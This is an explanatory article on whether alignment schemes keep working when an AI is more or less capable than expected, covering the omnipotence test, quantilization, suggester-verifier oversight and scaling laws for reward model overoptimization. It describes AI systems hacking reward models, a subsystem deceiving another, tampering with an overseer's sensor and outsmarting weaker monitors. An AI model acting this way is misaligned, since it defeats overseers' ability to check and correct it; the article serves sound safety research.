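# Robustness to scaling up, scaling down and relative scale in alignment schemes

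## What the three kinds of robustness mean and where they come from

A plan for making AI safe is robust to scale if it keeps working, or at least fails without doing harm, when the AI turns out to be more or less capable than the planners assumed. The term comes from a short post by Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. *Robustness to Scale* (2018) distinguishes robustness to scaling up, to scaling down and to relative scale.

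An alignment scheme is a procedure for training, checking or building an AI so that it does what its overseers intend. The policy is the AI model that people are training or supervising. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule a learner uses to pick its actions. The overseer evaluates the policy and may be a person, another model or a combination of the two.

Well-known schemes divide the work between policy and overseer differently. In reward modeling, a second model learns from human comparisons which outputs people prefer, and the policy then trains to score well with that model. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of an overseer, the judge, who picks the winner. In amplification, a person or model breaks a hard question into easier ones, passes those to copies of an AI and assembles the answers, so that the whole system can do more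 than any one copy. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and as a scheme it means inspecting the model's computation to catch bad intentions. All of these schemes depend on an assumption about how capable the parties are, and Garrabrant wanted people to notice when they were making one.

### The 2018 definitions

A scheme is robust to scaling up if its success does not depend on the AI being weak. Garrabrant described two ways a scheme can fail this test. In one, the designers expect an AI to carry out a task in a particular way, but it becomes smart enough to find ways they never thought of, some of them disastrous. In the other, the designers reward an AI for one thing and add restrictions so that the best remaining way to earn the reward has a side effect they want. A stronger AI gets around the restrictions and earns the reward without the side effect. In both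 cases, the AI's goal can stay the same. The scheme fails because it relied on the AI not finding certain options, and a more capable AI can find them.

Scaling down raises the opposite worry, that a scheme is safe only if the AI is capable enough. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts what humans would say and takes only the actions that the predicted humans would approve of. If the predictions are perfect, the predicted approval is as good as real approval. But if they are slightly off and the design stacks many predicted humans together, the errors can multiply until the system is pursuing what looks like a random goal. For example, if a chain needs 100 independent predictions to be right, and each is right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right only about 37% of the time.

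Garrabrant wanted a weakened system to fail gracefully, meaning that it stops being useful without causing harm. He thought it mostly impossible for such a system to keep doing its job. One commenter on the post gave guard dogs as an example from nature of a system that does not fail gracefully. A dog, taken as a scaled-down human guard, may bite an intruder whom a human would have recognized as a police officer by the uniform. People handle this by training the dog or keeping it on a leash until a human approves. The commenter thought the equivalent for a weak AI might be containment, with a person or a stronger system verifying its actions before it takes them.

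A scheme is robust to relative scale if it does not need its subsystems to be about equally powerful. The danger of relying on similar power is clearest in designs that set parts against each other, such as one part that suggests plans and another that looks for problems in them.

Garrabrant cared about robustness to scale because he thought AI was very early on a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, climbs steeply and levels off. Large differences in capability could therefore arrive very quickly, and he expected people to build both the scaled-up systems and the partially scaled-up ones in between. A scheme fitted to one level of capability would then soon be running at another. He also admitted that robustness to scale is very difficult to achieve. People might have to depend on systems that lack it and take care not to push them too far, and he accepted that someone could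 choose this knowingly. The terms caught on, and by the end of 2018, posts citing *Robustness to Scale* included work on limiting an AI's side effects and a review of existing approaches to alignment.

### A sharper wording

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the fullest restatement. It surveys the difficulties in explaining agents that are part of the world they act on and are themselves made of parts. Relative scale comes up because those parts can work against each other. The survey describes an agent with one subsystem whose only goal is accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes too capable relative to the first, it may start deceiving the first, since a false belief that things are going well satisfies its measure of success. Demski and Garrabrant call this a straw design and concede that treating the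 two subsystems as separate agents with goals is not particularly realistic. But they think the underlying conflict is hard to avoid, and even harder when nobody built the subsystems on purpose.

A system is robust to scaling up if it keeps behaving well as it gets better at optimizing. This idea is related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimize for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's omnipotence test applies the same idea to the extreme case of a hypothetical AI that can bring about any outcome it likes.

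On scaling down, they agree with Garrabrant that a weaker system may stop being useful, but add that it should "fail safely and without unnecessary costs". They also consider approximation, since a system might be safe if it learned human values very precisely, yet become increasingly misaligned as the learning gets less precise. Scaling down therefore matters even to people who expect AI to become very powerful. No real system maximizes anything exactly, so any safety argument that assumes a perfect learner needs further support before it applies to a real one.

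The survey illustrates relative scale with an example from ordinary machine learning, the generative adversarial network (GAN). One network, the generator, produces fakes, such as images, while a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real examples. Each improves by training against the other. If the discriminator gets too far ahead, it rejects every fake with near certainty, so the generator gets no information about which changes would improve its fakes, and training stalls. This failure is fairly benign because the engineers can see that training has failed and nobody is deceived. The mismatch in the two-part agent above is more dangerous because it leaves the system running on false beliefs while apparently working well. Assessing the danger of a scheme that needs matched parts therefore requires knowing what happens when they stop matching.

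Demski and Garrabrant do not treat a lack of robustness as fatal, but they ask anyone whose scheme lacks it to have a "strong reason" to think they are at the right scale. They are stricter about designs with intelligent parts, where they say an agent should not rely on outsmarting its own parts without a strong account of why that is always possible. To meet the first requirement, a developer who can't show that a scheme works at every level of capability can still try to show which level the system has reached, and that the scheme works there.

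### Relative to what?

In both texts, "relative scale" concerns subsystems of a single AI. Discussions of oversight need to apply the same idea to a policy and its overseer, who may be a human outside the AI. A commenter on a later post made this small extension by treating civilization as the part of the AI that holds its values, and asking whether the rest would cause trouble if that part worked badly.

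The two uses differ in practice because engineers can often keep two networks roughly level by training them together or holding one back, but they can't retrain a human overseer in the same way. As policies improve, they therefore tend to get further ahead of their overseers. The capability gap is how much more capable a policy is than its overseer on some stated measure, and this sense of relative scale matters most for schemes built on oversight. Debate involves both senses, since its two debaters may be unevenly matched and both may be far ahead of the judge.

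The three kinds of robustness overlap. When a policy improves and its overseer does not, the policy has scaled up and its scale relative to the overseer has changed. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A stronger overseer may close a capability gap, but it won't help a scheme that fails even when all its parts become more capable together.

### From a weaker AI to a weaker scheme

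*Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) revisited the idea of scaling down four years later. Adam Shimi wrote it at Conjecture, a London start-up working on alignment. He had long seen the idea as a criticism of people whose solutions worked in the limit, and nobody was close to having such a solution. He changed his mind when he decided that it was about reductions, by which he meant arguments that all of alignment comes down to solving one subproblem.

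In Garrabrant's example, the AI does most of the scheme's work because it predicts the humans, so weakening the AI is the same as executing the scheme less well. In other schemes, people or separate tools do the work, and Shimi proposed scaling down the scheme instead of the AI. His version doesn't require a finished solution, only an argument that some approach would be enough if done perfectly. One then asks how much of the argument still holds if the approach is merely done well. Shimi applied this test to the claim that interpretability alone would be enough, and to a more theoretical claim about many AIs serving many people. The second claim is that fully aligning one AI with one person is enough, because that AI could then solve the problem of many AIs and many people better than humans could.

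Shimi answered that the argument needs a very ambitious kind of success, in which the AI learns and pursues its user's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what the person would want if they knew more and had thought further. He thought researchers were more likely to have an AI that does what its user asks without killing them when the need arises. He added that most of the people he had seen defending the reduction were themselves working on this more modest goal.

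A commenter objected that this changed the definition, because Garrabrant was talking about an imperfect AI and Shimi about an imperfect approach or an imperfect understanding of the AI. The commenter could imagine a technique that tolerates an imperfect AI, but found it harder to see how any technique could tolerate flaws in itself, and asked for an example. Shimi agreed that the two differ, but replied that a flawed AI matters in the original example because it makes the scheme flawed, so his version generalizes an interesting part of the original. He also distinguished a flawed implementation, which will obviously fail, from one that only falls short of the strongest version. The reductions need the strongest version, and he saw no good reason to expect anyone to achieve it with enough confidence to drop other work.

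The reply is sound, but it means that Shimi's extended test establishes less than Garrabrant's original. The extended test can refute the claim that one approach is sufficient, but it doesn't establish that a partial version does harm. Garrabrant's system of predicted humans may do real damage when its predictions are poor, whereas a half-finished inspection method might only leave some problems undetected. A scheme can therefore pass Garrabrant's test and fail Shimi's, so it helps to say which one is meant.

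Another commenter suspected that the problem might be the idea of "human values" itself, rather than the AI or the scheme. The idea may be confused and lose something when anyone tries to spell it out, in which case even a perfect learner would have nothing precise to learn.

### Do all three matter?

One commenter on the 2018 post, who was developing their own scheme, was less interested in robustness to scaling down than in robustness to scaling up. The commenter saw no strong reason for concern if tests show that a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. This argument has some merit, because developers can test whether a current model is good enough but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. However, it assumes that they know the level at which the system would fail.

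The same commenter was ambivalent about relative scale, because one can often get strong empirical evidence about relative capabilities, as well as fairly good theoretical reasons. The commenter's own scheme probably needed only the assumption that a model after N+1 gradient updates is not much better than the model after N. This assumption looks safe, since a gradient update is a single small step of training.

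Garrabrant answered with asymmetric games, in which the two sides have different tasks and training may improve a model faster at one than at the other. If the assumption compares two successive versions of the model on the same task, it is probably true but too weak, because it leaves open how good the model is at proposing plans compared with finding their faults. If it compares one version's proposing with the other's fault-finding, it covers the case that matters, but it is a much stronger claim and the small size of a training step no longer supports it. The commenter conceded that asymmetric games are the interesting case and that the weak assumption is rarely enough. Evidence about relative capability has to compare the two roles as the scheme uses them, not just measure how good each model is in general.

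One commenter said that machine learning researchers think more often about scaling down and relative scale than about scaling up, because in current systems those problems are more common and harder to fix. Another, drawing on the study of complex systems, warned that even properties that look independent of scale usually hold only across some orders of magnitude.

In a 2019 discussion under the post *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether robustness to scaling up is worth the extra work. He agreed that a scheme able to survive a sudden gain in capability is desirable, all else equal, but he expected it to take a lot more time and effort, which the field might not have to spare. He preferred to build systems that are trying to do what people want, so that they never become powerful adversaries. His view depended on capabilities growing continuously,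 and he said he would be much less optimistic if he came to expect a discontinuous jump.

Yudkowsky, whom other participants quoted at length, expected general AI to gain power within a year of its arrival. He pointed to AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go in under a day of training. If he is right, it is reckless for an alignment scheme to assume that nobody will end up with far more capability than they intended.

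Much of their disagreement is therefore about speed, which was also the basis of Garrabrant's original worry. Demski gave another reason for wanting robustness that depends less on speed. He found it hard to argue strongly that a scheme works at a particular scale, except at scales where people can already experiment, though he conceded that arguments meant to hold at every scale are also hard to make. The researcher he was debating wanted something in between, namely techniques that keep working as computing power, model size and data grow by another N orders of magnitude, where N does not depend much on how large the models already are.

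## How to run the three tests on a scheme

Testing a scheme for robustness to scale means changing how capable its parts are, on paper or in an experiment, and seeing what happens. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the scheme's parts, including the people.
2. For each part, write down the capability that the scheme needs from it. This may be a floor (at least this good), a ceiling (no better than this) or a ratio to another part.
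3. Change one of these quantities at a time and hold the others fixed.
4. Record whether the scheme works, fails gracefully or fails harmfully.

The second step takes the most care, because a scheme can depend on a limit that nobody stated. In a simple scheme, for example, a suggester model proposes a batch of plans, a verifier model scores them, and the scheme carries out the plan with the highest score. A programmer watches with a pause button in case the suggester suddenly becomes more capable.

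| Part | What the scheme needs from it | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Suggester | Offers at least one good plan in each batch | Floor |
| Suggester | Can't affect the world except through its plans | Ceiling |
| Verifier | Scores the bad plans that the suggester finds below the good ones | Ratio to the suggester |
| Programmer | Presses the button before a new ability does damage | Ratio to the speed at which the suggester improves |

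A ratio should compare how well the two parts do their tasks in the scheme, not how capable they are in general. If those tasks produce winners and losers, Elo ratings can quantify the ratio, since the difference between two players' ratings gives a predicted win rate.

Floors are easier to check than ceilings. A developer can show that a model reaches a floor by having it do the task, but a model that does a task badly may still be capable of doing it well. Demski gave the example of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that imitated people only moderately well. It could imitate so many kinds of people that he thought it must be smarter than it appeared in any single imitation. A scheme with a ceiling therefore needs a margin for abilities the model has not shown.

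A scheme that fails one of the tests is still easier to manage if its designers know which assumption it depends on. One commenter on the post by Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had designed oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions. The commenter said these designs were robust to scale if their containment assumptions held and failed otherwise, so it was clear where to look for problems.

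### Separating absolute from relative scale

Changing one thing at a time is difficult when the overseer is a human whose abilities stay fixed. If the scheme breaks as the AI improves, either the AI's absolute capability or its lead over the overseer could be the cause.

To separate scaling up from relative scale, developers can first ask what happens if the AI and the overseer improve together, and then what happens if only one of them does. They can run both experiments when the overseer is a model. When the overseer is human, the first is only a thought experiment, but it still shows whether a better overseer would help.

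The pause button fails because of relative scale, when the suggester speeds up and the programmer doesn't. If the suggester improves ten times faster and the programmer also reacts ten times faster, the button works as well as before. By contrast, suppose an overseer judges an AI entirely by the reading on a sensor, and the AI becomes able to tamper with the sensor. Making the overseer smarter doesn't help much, since the reading looks the same to any overseer. That scheme works only up to a certain level of AI capability, and its designers need to protect the sensor or stop relying on it.

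### Scaling up: the omnipotence test

The simplest way to test for scaling up is to consider the most extreme case. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can directly choose any outcome. The design passes if the AI remains aligned, or at least fails safely. If the designers can predict that it would do something destructive, they should treat this as a bug now, however unlikely the AI is to gain such power.

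Yudkowsky argues that a predictable failure in an extreme case usually exposes a more general mistake. He imagines NASA discovering that a rare alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and blow up its engines. The engineers would conclude that the program had a major bug, even if the next such alignment was a century away. Similarly, a design that is safe only while the AI lacks some fact or option depends on a guess about what the AI can't do, and Yudkowsky doubts that people can put reliable upper limits on the power of an advanced AI.

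The pause button fails this test because it assumes that a programmer will always have time to react to a gain in capability. Yudkowsky would have the AI detect any new capability that nobody has approved and pause itself until someone approves it. He also prefers a list of permitted kinds of plan to a list of forbidden ones. If many strange new options become available, a list of forbidden plans will probably miss some of the bad ones, while a list of permitted plans excludes every new option until the users add it.

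As these examples show, the test is less demanding than its name suggests. An AI can pass by noticing that something odd has happened and stopping, so it doesn't need to use unlimited power well, or at all. Yudkowsky also accepts precautions that depend on estimates of an AI's real abilities, such as putting its hardware in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. He wants these only as a backup to an AI that isn't trying to get a signal out.

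One objection to testing a scheme in the limit is that no real system will ever be omnipotent, so a failure there may never matter. *Unbounded analysis* gives one reason to study the limit anyway, which is that a problem nobody can solve with infinite computing power is certainly unsolvable with less. This is true because a design that works on an ordinary computer also works on an infinite one, where it can leave the extra power unused. But the argument is about all possible designs, so it doesn't show that a particular scheme that is unsafe at full power is also unsafe at realistic scales. Some failures in the limit may be quirks of one idealized algorithm that nobody intends to build.

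In the discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, one participant gave another reason to take extreme cases seriously. They argued that even an AI that isn't hostile can end up somewhere extreme, because a search for high scores tends to go where the score is highest, and that is often an extreme. Shah found this helpful for understanding MIRI's position, but he didn't expect powerful AI to resemble a ruthless maximizer of one explicit goal. He thought such a system would break common-sense rules so often that it would be useless long before it reached human-level intelligence. He expected the systems people actually build to be uncertain about their goals and to pick up human caution, and he thought both would steer them away from extreme outcomes, which tend to be good for only a few goals. He also hoped that AIs would fail in smaller ways first, revealing dangers their designers had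 not imagined.

The answers to *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* contain a similar dispute. One participant described an agent with a learned value function, which scores outcomes, and a planner that searches for the plan with the best score. If the value function has errors that favor bad plans, the planner will search for those plans. A critic answered that sensible agents don't search through every possible plan. The critic argued that an agent that has learned to value diamonds builds on methods that have produced diamonds before, and has no particular reason to look for fakes that it would mistake for diamonds. The critic accepted that an agent could search for such errors, but denied that it necessarily would.

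So a scheme that fails the omnipotence test may still work in practice, but the failure identifies an assumption the scheme needs, such as a limited search or a cautious AI, and the designers then have to supply evidence for it. Good behavior at today's scale is weak evidence. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways that optimizing a proxy can go wrong, which they say tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger. The first is noise, as when a coach picks basketball players by height and finds that they play less well than their height suggested. The second is a proxy that doesn't cause what people want, the third is extreme cases where the usual correlation no longer holds, and the fourth is deliberate manipulation of the proxy. A scheme may show only the first problem in testing and the other three later.

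### Quantilization, a scheme built to pass

Broadly, designers can pass the omnipotence test either by giving the AI exactly the right goal or by building an AI that doesn't maximize. Jessica Taylor of MIRI took the second approach in 2015 with a method called quantilization.

A maximizer picks the action with the highest proxy score. A quantilizer starts instead from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction f and picks one at random, in proportion to the original weights. Let c be the average amount by which the score overestimates an action under the trusted distribution. In the worst case, all of the overestimation is in the fraction that the quantilizer keeps, so the expected overestimation of the action it picks is c/f.

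Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and c is 0.001. Keeping the top 1% limits the expected overestimation to 0.1. Keeping the top 0.1% raises the limit to 1, which is the whole scale, so the guarantee is worthless. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) states the same result in terms of harm. Choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of following the trusted distribution, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times. No other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a better expected score.

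The formula has no term for the AI's intelligence. A smarter quantilizer may rank the actions better, but it can't make any action more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, which is why the method is robust to scaling up. Quantilizing may also avoid a familiar problem with AIs that aim for a "good enough" result, which is that building a powerful maximizer can be an excellent way to get one. A quantilizer is unlikely to hand over to a maximizer if the trusted distribution gives that action a very low probability.

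Quantilization has serious drawbacks, however. Someone has to supply the trusted distribution and estimate c. Demski and Garrabrant warn that designers can keep adjusting f to improve apparent performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. In effect, quantilization replaces a ceiling on the AI's capability with a limit that the designers set and must resist loosening. Designers may also find no good value of f, because keeping too many actions gives mediocre results, and in some tasks every high-scoring action is harmful. One critic calculated that a quantilizer is roughly as powerful as a perfect optimizer that must describe its strategy in log2(1/f) bits. That is less than 7 bits when f is 1%, and the critic considered the idea a failure.

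Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. A quantilizer that makes three choices in a row, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to problems with many steps, but has to assume that the harm in each round is independent of the harm in the others. Quantilizing also gives an AI no special reason to make its successors quantilizers, so the protection may disappear if the AI modifies itself or builds another one.

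The rarer the errors in a reward, the harder an agent can safely optimize it. Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied an agent in a world where some states display a false reward. The agent explores until it has seen every state, then picks one at random from those whose displayed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. The threshold that gives the best guarantee is 1 minus the square root of the share of corrupt states, which is 0.9 if 1% of states are corrupt and 0.99 if 0.01% are. Setting the threshold this way requires knowing the share of corrupt states in advance.

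Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee applies. He split true performance into the reward the designers specified and a hidden part they left out, and assumed that human demonstrations do tolerably well on the hidden part on average. If the hidden part can be very bad but never very good, quantilization gives the best guarantee of any strategy. If it is unlimited in both directions, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee. In that case, a few wonderful actions might offset some terrible ones in the demonstrations' average, and a quantilizer could keep the terrible ones and drop the rest. A companion essay, *When to use quantilization*, suggests that fully general, autonomous tasks fall into this second case, because an action can have enormous consequences later.

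Carey also ran experiments on three simple tasks in which the written reward was misleading. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but its reward depended on how far to the right it was. In another, a simulated hopping robot had to move forward but earned reward by leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers wanted to prevent. Ordinary optimizers exploited the reward in all three tasks. The quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the optimizers every time. However, a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only when it kept the top 1%. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the one task where the theory guaranteed their performance.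 These results support quantilization as a protection against over-optimization, but give little reason to expect it to perform much better than imitation.

### Scaling down: weaken each part in turn

The test for scaling down is to weaken the parts on the list one at a time and see what the others do. A commenter on Shimi's *Robustness to Scaling Down* recommended doing this even when the part is unlikely to fail, and asking whether the remaining parts would take advantage and cause trouble. Some loss of usefulness is normal, so the result to look for is harm.

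In the scheme with the suggester and verifier, suppose the suggester becomes so weak that every plan in a batch is bad. Even if the verifier works perfectly and gives them all low scores, the scheme still carries out a bad plan, because it picks whichever one scores highest. If the designers add a minimum score, the scheme does nothing, which is a graceful failure. The two pause button designs differ in a similar way. If the programmer falls asleep, the original design carries on with its new, unapproved abilities, while Yudkowsky's version stays paused.

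Quantilization tolerates errors in its scores better than errors in its model of the trusted distribution. If the scores become pure noise, the quantilizer picks at random from the trusted distribution and behaves like an ordinary human demonstrator, which makes it less useful but no more dangerous. If its model of the trusted distribution is poor, its options may include actions that no human would take, and c no longer describes their average error. Carey pointed out that his own quantilizers had this weakness, because they learned from a limited sample of demonstrations and the guarantee applies only to the ideal method they approximated.

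The same commenter suggested a harsher version of the test, in which a capable adversary controls one part of the system and uses it to undermine the whole. A quantilizer withstands this surprisingly well if the adversary controls only the scores, because the limit of c/f holds for any ranking, including one the adversary chose. But an adversary who controls the trusted distribution can make the quantilizer do anything.

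### Relative scale: the suggester and the verifier

The suggester and verifier also show how quickly a mismatch can become dangerous. Suppose 1 in 10 of the suggester's plans is bad. The verifier catches nearly all of these, but 1 in 1,000 of all plans is bad and still outscores every good plan. If the batch contains even one such plan, the scheme carries out a bad plan. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of such plans and n is the number of plans in the batch.

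| Plans that fool the verifier | Best of 10 plans | Best of 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | Nearly 100% |

With the original verifier, picking the best of 10 plans selects a bad one about 1% of the time. If the suggester can produce 1,000 plans and the verifier stays the same, this rises to 63%. A verifier fooled by only 1 plan in 100,000 brings it back to 1%. A verifier fooled by every bad plan, which is 1 plan in 10, fails 65% of the time even with a batch of 10.

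As long as the risk is small, it is roughly n times p. If the suggester produces 100 times as many plans, the verifier must make mistakes 100 times less often to keep the chance of a bad plan at 1%. The scheme depends on this ratio. Even if the chance stays at 1%, the scheme may become more dangerous, because a bad plan from a more capable suggester could do more damage. The error rate doesn't measure this effect of absolute scale.

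A tester should try intermediate levels of verifier capability, as well as comparing a working verifier with one that is switched off. A verifier that scored plans at random would select a bad one 10% of the time, whatever the batch size. The verifier that is fooled by 1 plan in 1,000 would select a bad one much more often from a batch of 1,000, because picking the highest score favors its rare mistakes.

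The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the suggester doesn't target the verifier's weaknesses. If developers train the suggester to get high scores from the verifier, it may learn which kinds of bad plan score well and produce them more often, so that p rises along with n.

In a discussion of the omnipotence test, one participant questioned whether a design needs to be safe if one subsystem becomes omniscient and the others don't. The participant thought this was a nice property but an ambitious one, and didn't expect huge differences in power to go unnoticed. The participant also thought designers could often say fairly precisely how large a difference was safe. Another replied that in that case the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and limit that part or shut down.

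The two positions are compatible if the designers can measure the difference. Here they could require n times p to stay below 0.01 and reduce the batch size whenever it doesn't. But to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 plan in 100,000 fools the verifier, they would need to test about 300,000 plans and find none that did. They would also need an independent way to tell which plans were bad.

How capable a verifier has to be also depends on how much easier it is to check a plan than to make one. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Brown (2025) presented slides by Stephen McAleer, who argued that small, trustworthy models won't be able to monitor much more capable ones for long because the stronger models will eventually outsmart them. Brown considered this a valid concern, but thought a weaker model might still manage because monitoring is the easier task. If he is right, the verifier can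 be further behind the model it monitors, but the scheme still needs some minimum ratio between their capabilities.

McAleer proposed training the verifier against a generator that is trained to fool it, on tasks where the right answer is known. As the generator finds new tricks, the verifier learns to catch them, so neither should get far ahead. Brown noted that the verifier might be reliable only on tasks like these, and developers would have to hope that its skill carried over to tasks where nobody knows the right answer.

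## Reward modeling under the three tests

Reward modeling is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a language model into a useful assistant. It has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every output a score, and a larger difference in score means a more confident prediction. In the usual formula, people prefer output A to output B with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the scores. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%, and if A is one point ahead, it is 73%.
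3. Developers train the policy to produce outputs with high scores.

The third step usually uses reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. A simpler alternative is best-of-n selection, in which the policy produces n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score.

Developers need a reward model because training produces too many outputs for people to judge. But the model's score is only a proxy reward and contains errors. A policy that trains against it for long enough may learn to exploit those errors, which is called reward hacking.

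### Scaling up: the overoptimization law

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far developers can optimize a policy against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

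For best-of-n selection, the results fitted a simple law:

true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting policy. The starting policy has a true reward of 0. The coefficient α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it as d grows. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at d = α/β.

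Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each value of d corresponds to a number of answers:

| d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from (n) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | About 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | About 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | About 24 million | 0 |

In this example, the proxy reward keeps rising as the number of answers grows, but choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from 6, and choosing from more than 24 million is worse than taking the first answer.

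One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A small proxy chose "A sponge" from 10 answers, and a rambling answer about a tornado from 100, which had a higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. Single prompts are erratic, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many. Gao and colleagues proposed the law after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the average when they went up to 60,000.

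Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different law, d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. This method moved the policy much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so a safe value of d for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers often add to keep the policy close to its starting point, only had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't raise the true reward available at a given distance.

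Larger reward models helped, because β fell smoothly as they grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In the example above, halving β would double both the highest true reward and the distance at which it occurs. But any β above zero still produces a peak, so reward modeling is not robust to scaling up. It doesn't fail gracefully either, because beyond d = α/β the policy is worse than before training. Developers can still use reward modeling safely if they know roughly where the peak is and stop there.

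The law may also be too optimistic for very capable policies. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extreme outputs, where patterns from the reward model's training data no longer hold. For example, longer answers may usually be better in that data, but an answer can be too long. None of their policies was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the law might fail for policies that were.

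### How the law has held up

Some newer methods train the policy directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the scaling law for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, so dropping the reward model doesn't remove the problem.

The rise and fall is not inevitable, however. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, the true reward from best-of-n selection always rises, always falls or changes direction exactly once as n grows. The outcome depends on the kind of error in the proxy. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a reward model that scores every answer one point too high still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n selection works as well as it would with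 the true reward.

An experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports this distinction. It trained a policy against several deliberately degraded checkers, on a task where a program can check every answer exactly. Errors that preserved the ranking of answers did no harm, but checkers that were too generous lowered true reward.

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean law for the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization adds little gain and risks exploiting the proxy. K should therefore grow with log M, so doubling K requires squaring M.

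The test used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99% of the variation in the highest true reward, although log M explained almost as much. The reward grows slowly with more comparisons, since going from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

Developers can also collect fresh preferences as the policy changes and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the true reward. This offsets part of the decline but doesn't reduce the errors that α reflects, such as random noise in the scores. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested retraining and found that the most robust approach was to pool the data from all rounds and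 restart from the original policy each time. Reward models with 160 million parameters consistently did better than those with 70 million, so retraining didn't make up for a small reward model.

### Scaling down: a weak reward model

A very weak reward model is close to useless. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models performed little better than chance, whatever their size. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, but training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

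Best-of-n selection limits the damage in this case because, like a quantilizer that keeps the top 1/n of its options, it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so it can push the policy a long way toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

A mediocre reward model causes a different problem because it works at first. If β in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.25, the true reward would peak at 0.5 with about 6 answers and return to zero with about 147. A developer who chose from 147 answers because that number was ideal for a better reward model would lose the entire gain.

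This does not show up in the proxy reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and science questions. A verifier model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the policy's reward depended on how many the answer met. The researchers compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used a panel of three leading models to check both.

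With the weak verifier, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's scores leveled off. Among criteria that the verifier newly counted as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, that share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

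Testing a reward model's accuracy beforehand is not enough to predict how good a policy it will produce. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models as judges of short stories and trained policies on their verdicts. They saved one judge at several stages of its training. The version that agreed with the gold model on 79% of a fixed set of stories produced a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers a possible reason for this. A reward model can rank answers accurately but give them nearly equal scores, which makes the policy learn slowly.

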